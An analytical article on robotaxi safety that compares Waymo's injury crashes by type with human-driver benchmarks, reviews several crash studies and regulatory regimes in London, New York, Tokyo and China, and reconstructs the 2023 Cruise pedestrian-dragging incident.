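A city's overall crash rate doesn't show which situations produce the crashes. Most of the injury crashes in Waymo's record so far did not happen at busy intersections or around pedestrians, though we would expect most to happen there if those are what make a city hard for robotaxis.

### Waymo's injury crashes by type

Waymo sorts its injury crashes by type and compares each count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles in the same five cities.

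| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after someone else's collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
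| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

Intersection crashes make up about 40% of human drivers' injury crashes but only 8% of Waymo's 183. Nearly half of Waymo's are rear-end collisions, compared with about one in six for human drivers. Waymo had one injury crash with another vehicle at an intersection every 18 million miles, while human drivers would have had one every 670,000. Waymo had one injury crash with a pedestrian every 39 million miles, while human drivers would have had one every 2.9 million.

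The counts are small, but the reductions are too large to be chance. The 95% range for the reduction is about 85% to 97% for pedestrian crashes and 94% to 98% for intersection crashes. But seven pedestrian crashes across five cities are far too few to show in which city the cars have the most difficulty with pedestrians.

The nine groups add up to 167 crashes. The other 16 were probably head-on and backing collisions, two categories that Waymo uses but leaves out of its injury figures. Human drivers would have had about 35 such crashes, so the reduction is only a little over half.

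Waymo's researchers had already found the same pattern over 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted the company's crashes and those in police records into the same eleven types and compared the rates per mile, with the adjustments for location and unreported injuries that Waymo uses for its city figures. Intersection crashes between vehicles showed the largest reduction. Waymo has since driven nearly five times as far, and only single-vehicle crashes now show a reduction as large.

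Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for unreported injuries, but not for unreported airbag crashes. At intersections, Waymo had 12 crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 241 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 95%. The correction for unreported injuries therefore explains little of Waymo's lower crash rate at intersections.

Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction, with Waymo's cars having 61% fewer T-bone and angle crashes per mile than human drivers (range 41% to 74%). The 23 Waymo crashes they counted all happened before 2025, and many hurt nobody. The gap between 61% and 96% suggests that Waymo's cars are better at avoiding serious collisions at junctions than minor ones.

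Counts per mile also don't account for how often a car crosses other people's paths. A robotaxi that chose routes with half as many left turns would have about half as many left-turn crashes without driving any better. Waymo doesn't publish how many turns its cars make, so some of the reduction may come from its choice of routes. But routes can't explain most of it. Waymo would have to cross traffic about 1/27 as often as human drivers to get from 404 crashes to 15, which no taxi could do while serving downtown San Francisco.

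Waymo's cars improve least on human drivers in collisions that other people can cause while the robotaxi is stopped or staying in its lane. These include rear-end and head-on collisions. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where 13 were expected, and the difference could be chance. This pattern supports the explanation that Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities because other drivers can hit its cars on any street.

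### Pedestrians and cyclists

The choice of human benchmark matters more for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than for other crashes, because people walk and cycle mostly in city centres. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across whole urban areas. Their human rate for crashes with pedestrians is 0.084 per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark works out at 0.34. The table applies both rates to Waymo's 271 million miles.

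| | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, Teoh and colleagues' human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 14 |

Part of the difference comes from the correction for unreported injuries. Without it, the expected totals in Waymo's benchmark would be 63 pedestrian crashes and 44 cyclist crashes. Most of the rest probably comes from where the miles were driven. San Francisco accounts for 12% of the human miles in the IIHS study but 30% of Waymo's miles. The IIHS rate also includes many miles in outer suburbs where hardly anyone walks, so it is too low for the streets Waymo uses.

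The lower benchmark is still useful as a strict test. Waymo had 69% fewer pedestrian crashes than this benchmark, a gap too large to be chance. It had 34% fewer cyclist crashes, but the difference between nine crashes and the expected 14 could easily be luck. Waymo is probably much safer than human drivers around cyclists too, but that conclusion depends on Waymo's own benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues' counts of Waymo's crashes are too small to settle the question. Only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes were serious enough to include. The cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human rate, with a range from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

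Their reading of the reports is more informative about how these crashes happen. Across all companies, including cars with safety drivers, they kept 20 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. The automated car was the striking vehicle in only three. In the others, the person ran into the car or the crash involved several vehicles. But the researchers judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in six of the 20. A car can cause a crash without being the striking vehicle, for example by turning across a cycle lane so that a cyclist hits it.

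### The mix of crashes across all operators

Researchers can't calculate crash rates for operators that don't publish their driverless miles. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. ADS stands for automated driving system. Of the 2,450 crashes that operators had reported under the SGO, Jang kept the 828 from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of police-reported human crashes exists. In 576 of those 828, the car had no human driver aboard.

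Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each crash from the operator's description, using the national sample's list of crash types. Jang then applied two filters to remove minor incidents that human drivers would never report. One kept crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. The other, like IIHS's, kept crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang accepted a difference from human drivers only if it appeared with both filters.

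A robotaxi being towed is a poor sign that a crash was serious, because operators collect any car that can't continue by itself, even if the damage is slight. Only the robotaxi was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing collisions looked ten times as common among robotaxis as among human drivers, but no backing collisions remained when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

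Two crash types made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes in every comparison. In turn-across-path crashes, one vehicle turns across another's route, such as in an unprotected left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Their share of robotaxi crashes was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

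These figures don't measure how often robotaxis crash. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles, 2 of them in left turns. One robotaxi fleet has 5 crashes per million miles, 0.5 of them in left turns, and another has 20, with 2 in left turns. Left turns make up 10% of both fleets' crashes, half the human share. But the first fleet has left-turn crashes at a quarter of the human rate, while the second has them at the same rate as human drivers and has twice as many crashes overall.

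Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers do. These crashes still make up almost three times as large a share of Waymo's injury crashes as of human drivers', because Waymo's rates of other crash types are even further below human rates.

Where mileage data exist, a crash type's share of all crashes can be converted to a rate per mile. Operators fill in the federal form differently, so keeping only crashes whose driver field is "none" leaves 456, of which 455 belong to Waymo. In that group, the share of turn-across-path crashes is 0.09 to 0.32 times the human share. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's total crash rate at 0.32 times the human rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.03 to 0.10, or 90% to 97% fewer turn-across-path crashes per mile. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different human drivers for comparison, but it is close to Waymo's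 own figure of 96% fewer intersection crashes of all types.

The weakest part of the method is the language model's reading of the reports. Its crash type agreed with the coded fields of the federal form in 74% of the cases that Jang could check, but those fields can't confirm whether a crash was a turn across someone's path. As a cautious test, Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn as a turn-across-path crash. The robotaxis' share was still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which robotaxis drive, the robotaxis' share by this count was 1.24 times the human share, so in that comparison the finding depends on trusting the language model.

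### Why another study found more crashes while turning

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents of automated vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human drivers in California, matching accidents that happened in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of an accident were 1.98 times as high as human drivers' when turning and 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk.

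A case-control study of this kind starts with accidents and doesn't record how many turns each group made safely, so the odds ratio of 1.98 doesn't show that automated vehicles have twice the risk in each turn. If a fifth of the automated vehicles' accidents happened while turning, against 11% of comparable human accidents, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.12, and the ratio about 2. A robotaxi that turns twice as often per mile as a commuter could produce this result while being just as safe in each turn, and taxis working short trips downtown probably do turn more often.

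The two studies also include different vehicles. Abdel-Aty and Ding combined driverless cars with cars that have driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, while Jang included only cars with nobody at the wheel. If a Tesla owner takes over badly halfway through a turn and crashes, the crash could therefore count in Abdel-Aty and Ding's results but not in Jang's. Abdel-Aty and Ding's data on accidents involving automated cars comes partly from California reports that include even the slightest contact, while their data on accidents involving human-driven cars comes from police records.

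"Turning" includes right turns and turns into a stream of traffic as well as turns across a path. It may also include cases where another car clips a robotaxi that has paused during a turn. Robotaxis could have many small collisions like these and still seldom turn in front of an oncoming car. Jang says the two results aren't directly comparable and didn't try to reconcile them crash by crash. Jang's result is more relevant to unprotected left turns because it isolates the manoeuvre and excludes supervised cars.

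### Milder crashes on busier streets

Data from San Francisco suggest that robotaxi crashes may not be most severe on the busiest streets. In *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment*, Jiao, Baik and colleagues (2025) studied 496 crashes that companies reported to California between 2019 and 2024. About 70% happened at an intersection, and 83% of all the crashes caused minor damage or none. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a crash would be severe, meaning moderate or major, from the shops, buildings, junctions, bus stops and land use within 400 metres.

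The model predicted that crashes would be more severe in the residential districts in the west of the city than downtown. Housing, schools and open space raised the predicted severity, while shops, entertainment and mixed use lowered it. Even small shopping streets in the western districts had lower predicted severity than their surroundings. The number of intersections nearby affected the predictions less than land use did.

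Low speed is the obvious explanation for why downtown crashes tend to be less serious. A car at 25 miles an hour has 2.8 times the kinetic energy of one at 15, and downtown traffic rarely lets a car go fast. Teoh and colleagues found that incidents reported by all companies were more serious at higher speeds. They judged that 14% were serious enough for a police report when the automated car was stopped, about a quarter when it was moving at up to 10 miles an hour, and 43% when it was going between 11 and 44. Low speed would also explain why San Francisco has more minor crashes per mile than Phoenix but about the same rate of injury crashes.

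Jiao and colleagues suggest that people in residential areas also jaywalk more and that children and joggers are less likely to react in time. They had no data on speed or on what pedestrians were doing, so they couldn't test either explanation.

The evidence for the pattern itself is weak. The model was right 78% of the time, but guessing "not severe" every time would have been right about 83% of the time. Only one of the 45 features measured differed between severe and mild crashes at the usual 5% threshold, and about two would be expected to by chance. The one that differed was not residential land, the model's most important feature.

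Companies must also report crashes that happened while a human was driving, and these make up 43.8% of the total. The severity scale starts at "no damage", so it appears to measure damage to vehicles rather than injuries to people. A pedestrian can break a hip without denting the car, so such a scale would make crashes on busy streets look less severe than they are. The reports contain hardly any crashes at sunrise or sunset, so Abdel-Aty and Ding's high figure for dawn and dusk may be based on few cases.

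### Does caution move the crashes to other drivers?

A robotaxi that brakes hard for everyone near a kerb may avoid hitting pedestrians but leave the driver behind too little time to stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 miles an hour, 12 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 10 metres, so the driver behind has about 22 metres to stop. That driver travels nearly 17 metres before braking and needs another 10 to stop, so the cars collide. If the robotaxi brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind has more than 40 metres and can stop easily.

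Jang found that for every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a robotaxi, there were only about 12 in which the robotaxi hit another vehicle. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind. Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern for Waymo, whose vehicles were hit from behind 13 times and hit another vehicle from behind twice.

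If this ratio holds for all 88 of Waymo's rear-end injury crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front in about 10 of them and were hit from behind in about 78. The 169 crashes expected of human drivers split into about 85 of each. Nearly all of Waymo's improvement therefore comes from hitting the car in front less often, while other drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars almost as often as they do into anyone else's. Airbag crashes show the same pattern, with Waymo's cars hit from behind in about 30, against 28 or 29 for human drivers.

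Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human drivers' cars. With only 13 crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from 65% less often to 3% more often. These figures give no indication that Waymo's braking has caused a large increase in rear-end crashes. It could still have caused some, because a car that brakes earlier and more smoothly than a person should be hit less often, and that reduction could hide them.

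Jang considered whether abrupt braking might distort the ratio. Jang reasoned that if it did, robotaxis would be stationary more often than human-driven cars when somebody ran into them, but they were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This check is not convincing, because a car that brakes sharply is often still moving when it is hit a second later, so hard braking could just as well lower the stationary share.

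In other kinds of crash, robotaxis were stationary far more often than human drivers. When two cars going straight on crossing roads collided, the robotaxi had stopped in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human drivers in the same position. In sideswipes between cars going the same way, the shares were 65% for robotaxis and 6% for human drivers. In crashes where one car turned into another's path, they were 42% and 5%.

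This has two plausible explanations, with opposite implications. The robotaxi may have detected the other car and stopped before the impact, making the crash milder. Or it may have stopped halfway through a junction because of uncertainty in its planner, and another driver failed to get round it. The shares alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Waymo's comparison would miss some of the harm that a robotaxi's caution does to others, because it includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly, and the car behind it stops in time but a third car hits that second car, the crash isn't counted. Police records also leave out human drivers who provoke a crash without contact, so the comparison is fair only if robotaxis provoke such crashes about as often as people do. Operators have to report a crash to the federal government if someone alleges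 that their car contributed to it, even without contact, so researchers could look for these cases.

Crash counts also leave out delay. If a robotaxi waits 50 seconds for a gap before turning left and eight cars are stuck behind it, their drivers lose almost seven minutes in total. Waymo measures how long its cars hold up other vehicles but doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 96% reduction at intersections came from making other people wait.

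## Dense cities and operators without comparable public data

Waymo does not publish figures on delays, but it does publish crashes and driverless miles for five American cities. The densest of these, San Francisco, has about 7,000 residents per square kilometre, compared with about 11,000 in Inner London, 15,000 in Tokyo's 23 central wards and 28,000 in Manhattan. If crowded streets make driving hard for a computer, the effect should be clearest in the last three places, but by September 2026 none of them had a taxi service without a human at the wheel. Driverless taxis do run in some dense Chinese cities, but their operators publish few figures that outsiders can check.

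### London's first service has drivers

On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve began selling rides in self-driving cars in London. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* reports a fleet of 15 Ford Mustang Mach-Es, which can go anywhere in the city but not to the airport. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel of each car, ready to take over.

Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told CBS News that London had more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times as much roadwork. London also has about eleven times as many residents as San Francisco, so a tenfold citywide total wouldn't by itself mean busier streets. If Kendall meant ten times as many people at a typical crossing, a turning car there would have ten times the exposure to pedestrians and cyclists.

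Journalists describe the difficulty of driving in London in terms of its layout. The Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) mentions narrow and convoluted roads, and The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) mentions a medieval street plan and jaywalking pedestrians, though crossing against the signal is legal in Britain. London's many roundabouts could make driving easier because they have fewer conflict points than crossroads, or harder because a car entering one without signals has to find a gap in traffic.

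Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless passenger services on 15 May, so the law doesn't force Uber and Wayve to keep a driver, although CBS News reports that regulators don't yet allow full autonomy. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the two companies instead had their cars licensed as private hire vehicles, the category that covers ordinary Uber cars. Under that licence, a driver must sit at the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey. By 4 September, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless scheme.

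Popa concludes that the driver is there for legal rather than technical reasons. That is only partly convincing, because the companies could have waited for a driverless permit, which would have required proving that the software was good enough. But the launch came less than four months after the scheme opened, so the paperwork alone might explain their choice. Uber's head of autonomous mobility told the Associated Press that the approval process was still under way and that nobody knew how long it would take. The driver's presence therefore gives little indication of how well Wayve's software performs in London.

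Waymo is following its usual sequence in London. Its staff began driving cars manually in December 2025, according to Leggett's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (2026). Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) reported that about 24 cars were on the streets by late January. On 14 April, Waymo (2026) announced that the software was driving with specialists at the wheel. The company had used tens of thousands of manually driven miles to build a simulated London for training. It hoped to open a driverless service by the end of the year if the government approved. Baidu is also preparing to enter the city.

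### What Britain requires before the driver leaves

An operator that wants to remove the driver needs an exemption from rules such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended, official recognition that the car can drive itself, and a permit to carry passengers. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out the process. Officials review the operator's safety case, audit the company and run spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The agency that issues the passenger permit also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, so in London, Transport for London can block a driverless taxi that has passed every technical test.

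The British standard requires the car to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is stricter than matching the average driver. Suppose average drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles and careful ones have 2.5. A robotaxi with 3 would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the standard.

The British government proposes to judge the safety of self-driving cars by their behaviour, such as how well they anticipate hazards and how they treat pedestrians, rather than by a numerical test. According to the Department for Transport's consultation on its safety principles, *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the pilots will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. For example, if Uber and Wayve's 15 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, as Waymo's do, they would need about a year to cover the 800,000 miles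 that could show an injury rate below that of American human drivers. The safety drivers in the cars would also prevent some crashes.

Under one draft principle, an operator that compares its cars with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. Waymo's published benchmark would meet neither requirement, because it uses average drivers in American counties. A British benchmark may be hard to build, because the department warns that problems in some police forces' crash records have made local comparisons unreliable.

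Britain could still end up with better public data than the United States. Operators of driverless pilots must report collisions within 24 hours, record their miles, including those driven empty, and report trips the cars failed to complete. The department also wants information on how the cars affect traffic flow and how much they depend on remote assistance. Waymo collects these figures on stoppages but doesn't publish them. Under the scheme, the department may share data with researchers, and with the public where there is a public interest, but it doesn't have to.

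These reporting duties don't apply to cars with safety drivers, so they don't cover the Uber and Wayve service. The government expects to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in late 2027. Under the Act, it can require operators to report both incidents and miles driven, as PACTS (2024), a British road safety charity, explains. It can also order police forces, Transport for London and the boroughs to report incidents, which would provide a check on the companies' reports. The government must also publish a yearly assessment, but the first twelve-month period starts only when it authorises the first vehicle under the full law, so the first assessment is unlikely before late 2028.

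### New York's politics

In 2025 New York City gave Waymo a six-month permit to test its cars, according to *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026). The permit covered up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn, with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo has published no takeover rate from these tests, so outsiders can learn little from them about how its software handled Manhattan's crosswalks.

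Waymo has not been able to go further. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots in New York state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later. Popa (2026) argues in *New York City has defeated Waymo* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the taxi industry and labour unions kept the company out of the city. The withdrawal supports this explanation, because the plan covered only the suburbs and smaller cities, where the streets are no harder than many that Waymo already uses.

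Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Most of that apparently had nothing to do with robotaxis, since an Uber-backed group that campaigned for changes to car insurance reported $12.7 million. In September, a new Waymo-backed group began campaigning for self-driving cars in the state. Its supporters include a former commissioner of the state's motor vehicles department (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

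In July, a Hunter College team led by former New York traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire cars. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, gives the revised result, in which Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo has never run a driverless service in New York, so its data must come from other cities. If its injury rate were twice as high in New York, the 62% advantage would fall to 24%. If the rate were 2.6 times as high, there would be no advantage. Waymo's highest injury rate in any city so far is 1.7 times its lowest.

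Tesla has avoided the permit process. Its Cybercabs, which normally have no steering wheel, appeared in Manhattan and Brooklyn in the late summer of 2026 with steering wheels and people in the driver's seat. According to the city's transportation department, Tesla was testing a "supervised" system, which legally isn't autonomous and needs no permit (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Tesla hadn't told the department that the cars were there. Waymo was also running software on New York's streets with a person ready to take over, but it needed the city's approval, and the city can attach data requirements only to companies that need approval.

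### Tokyo's hundred cars

Tokyo is closer to a driverless service. In April 2025 Waymo brought its cars to seven central wards, including Shinjuku and Shibuya (The Robot Report lists all seven). Professional drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu first drove them manually. The software now drives, but Nihon Kotsu's drivers were still on board in September 2026 (News On Japan, *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*). The companies hope to carry their first passengers without a driver in 2027 and then expand to about 100 cars (Waymo, *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*). They still need permits, and Waymo hasn't finished testing.

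Even on that schedule, the first public riders will come at least 20 months after the first cars, compared with a little over a year in Dallas. Tokyo's density may explain some of the gap, as may left-hand traffic, Japanese approvals and the work of fitting Waymo's cars into a local taxi company and its app. Japan has also been more cautious about driverless taxis than the United States and China, according to Malay Mail (2026), though a Tokyo researcher quoted there thinks the government wants the first ones by 2027. Waymo will test cars with Toyota in Japan next year (Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*), and Wayve and Uber also plan to expand to Tokyo.

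Waymo says its cars cope well with Tokyo's narrow roads and dense crowds but gives no takeover rate. It also says they are "over 15 times safer than human drivers". That fits its record for serious-injury crashes, of which it has had about three and human drivers would have had 58, or 19 times as many. With only three crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 90 times. The claim doesn't fit its record for all injury crashes, which are about 5.5 times rarer than human drivers'. All of the driving behind these records was in the United States, where traffic keeps right, and no city in the data is as dense as central Tokyo.

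### Chinese services

China has driverless taxis in several big cities, and Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest service. Pony.ai charges for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide does so in Beijing and Guangzhou. Each reported a fleet of a little over 1,000 robotaxis around the start of 2026. WeRide's total includes cars abroad.

A company can truthfully claim to run driverless cars in some of the world's most crowded cities while most of its cars avoid the crowds. Beijing's driverless services grew up in Yizhuang, a development zone with wide, modern roads on the city's south-eastern edge, and Guangzhou's largely in Nansha, a new district about 50 kilometres from the old centre. In Hong Kong, Baidu's driverless tests are on the airport island, far from the packed streets of Kowloon. Shenzhen is a better test of driving in crowds because the services there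 reach busy business districts.

Baidu's best-known safety claim, made in November 2025, is that its cars average about one airbag deployment every 10 million kilometres. That is 0.16 per million miles, compared with 0.23 to 0.32 for Waymo in its five cities, which makes Baidu's cars look 30% to 50% safer. But Waymo counts a crash if an airbag fires in any vehicle involved, and Baidu may count only its own. Baidu's cars may also drive more slowly, and slow crashes are less likely to set off an airbag. To tell whether Baidu's cars are safer, outsiders would need its crashes and miles for each city, along with the crash rate of human drivers on the same roads.

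Chinese regulators don't publish national data on robotaxi crashes like the data American regulators compile under the Standing General Order, but they have the means to collect it. Transport ministry guidelines from 2023 require cars to store data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash, and local governments license each service and decide where it may run. They could make operators report driverless kilometres and injury crashes by district, which would separate the results for Yizhuang from those for central Beijing. Wuhan would be the most useful place to start, because its service began in 2022 and has covered much of the city, though the halt in March 2026 would leave a gap in the data.

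### American operators with crashes but no miles

The same problem exists in the United States, where federal law requires every operator to report crashes but not miles driven. Zoox reports its Las Vegas crashes, but without its mileage nobody outside the company can tell whether five crashes, for example, would be a good or bad record.

Tesla's cars had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October 2026. Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses would have had about 12 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a rough comparison with Tesla's fleet as a whole. But Tesla's miles are spread across eight places in Texas and Florida, so the average is only one or two expected crashes in each, far too few to show where its cars do worse. In 2025 Tesla also had the descriptions in its federal crash reports blacked out as confidential. The IIHS researchers and Jang both used these descriptions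 to sort crashes by type and seriousness, so neither method would work on reports without them.

Tesla began its San Francisco Bay Area rides with human drivers, under the kind of permit that chauffeur services use. Because a person is at the wheel, the rules for driverless cars and most of their data requirements do not apply. The same is true of Uber and Wayve in London and of Tesla's tests in New York. Regulators therefore receive the least information during testing, when takeovers by the driver could show how difficult a city is.

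| Place | Who could require data | What would allow a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| London | Department for Transport | Miles, collisions and stoppages for every self-driving taxi, including those with safety drivers |
| New York | State and city transport agencies | Takeovers and miles by borough, including "supervised" tests |
| Tokyo | Transport ministry and the city's public safety commission | Takeovers before launch, then driverless miles and crashes by ward |
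| Chinese cities | Local governments that license each service | Driverless kilometres, injury crashes and stoppages by district |
| United States | NHTSA | Driverless miles by city, alongside the crash reports it already collects |

Reporting miles by city would take operators little effort, since they already record every trip. They may object that city figures reveal business plans, which is a reasonable concern during the first weeks in a new market but a weak one once a service is open to everyone. Takeover counts would need more care, as California's disengagement reports showed.

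### Cities that operators choose

Waymo's injury rate varied little across its five measured cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. Waymo chose those cities, and it launches only where it forecasts that its cars will be safe enough, so the similar rates might reflect that selection rather than software that performs about equally well in any city.

Suppose an operator's true injury rates in eight cities would be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5 per million miles, making the hardest city five times as dangerous as the easiest. If the operator can forecast these rates reasonably well and opens only where they are below 1, the public will see data from the four easiest cities, where the highest rate is 1.8 times the lowest. The data would be accurate but would leave out the four hard cities, so people may conclude that cities hardly differ. The same thing can happen within a city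 if the operator avoids its worst junctions.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how strong this effect is. San Francisco weakens the case for it, because Waymo went there early even though the city's human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Operators also have a financial reason to enter crowded places. The forecasts are imperfect, so operators will probably enter some cities that turn out to be hard. Still, an outsider who used the five cities to predict Waymo's crash rate in Manhattan would be assuming that Manhattan is like the places Waymo has already picked.

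New York's lack of robotaxis is also poor evidence that its streets are too hard for them, since its politicians stopped the service before Waymo could show whether its cars were ready. Besides difficult streets, strong taxi unions, slow regulators, too few customers or the lack of a depot can keep robotaxis out of a city. A willing local government can bring them sooner, as it helped to do in Wuhan, which got driverless taxis years before London or Tokyo.

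Tokyo could provide the first good test of whether Waymo's injury rate holds up outside the cities in its published data. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving as much as Waymo's cars do in the US, would cover 800,000 miles in about eight weeks. At the rates Waymo has recorded so far, the fleet would have about one injury crash every three or four months. If the rate were the same in Tokyo, five in the first eight weeks would be very unlikely.

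## Incidents on the street and what they show

If Waymo publishes a crash rate for Tokyo, it will show how often the cars crash there but not why. Accounts of single incidents are better at explaining why, because a well-documented one can trace a failure to perception, prediction, planning or the staff supporting the car. That helps to separate the effect of a city's streets from mistakes the software would have made anywhere.

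### The woman Cruise's software lost

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She got past the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and its driver fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

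Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| 2.0 | The software loses track of her | 17.6 |
| 0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
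| 0 | Impact | 18.6 |

The robotaxi sped up during the whole 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because its software forecast, correctly, that she would be gone when it arrived. California law, however, requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk. The software then made a serious prediction error. It did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other, even though its forecast paths for the woman and the Nissan already pointed to a possible collision. Perception failed next, and for the last two seconds the software recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently.

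Cruise's investigators found that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking the moment she entered its lane. Hard braking from 18.4 miles an hour takes about 4.8 metres, and she was 6.6 metres away, so the car had only a fifth of a second to react. Even gentle braking, started half a second after the Nissan hit her, would have stopped the car roughly 4 metres short.

After the impact, the software mistook the collision for a blow to the car's side and began to pull over, which Cruise had designed it to do to avoid blocking traffic. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

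Cruise recalled 950 cars. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update that the company installs itself. Cruise said that with the new version the car would have stayed where it was, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025). By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company hadn't disclosed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 (TechInformed).

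Little about this crash was specific to San Francisco. A driver can knock a pedestrian into the next lane on any road with two lanes each way. Koopman does suggest that local pressure may have contributed indirectly. Critics in the city had attacked Cruise for months over cars that stopped in the road, which may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane immediately. If so, the design reduced stoppages but made this crash worse.

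Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). At that rate, a company of Cruise's size could go years between such crashes, while Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would have one every 3 to 25 weeks.

### A child at a school and a reporter at a crosswalk

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had been hidden from view until the last moment. According to the NTSB, which used video to trace her steps, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign by an elementary school during morning drop-off. She got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 miles an hour, hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries.

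Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, those speeds imply that the car braked over about 3.6 metres and the human would have braked over 1.3. The car therefore reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have, which is believable for a computer.

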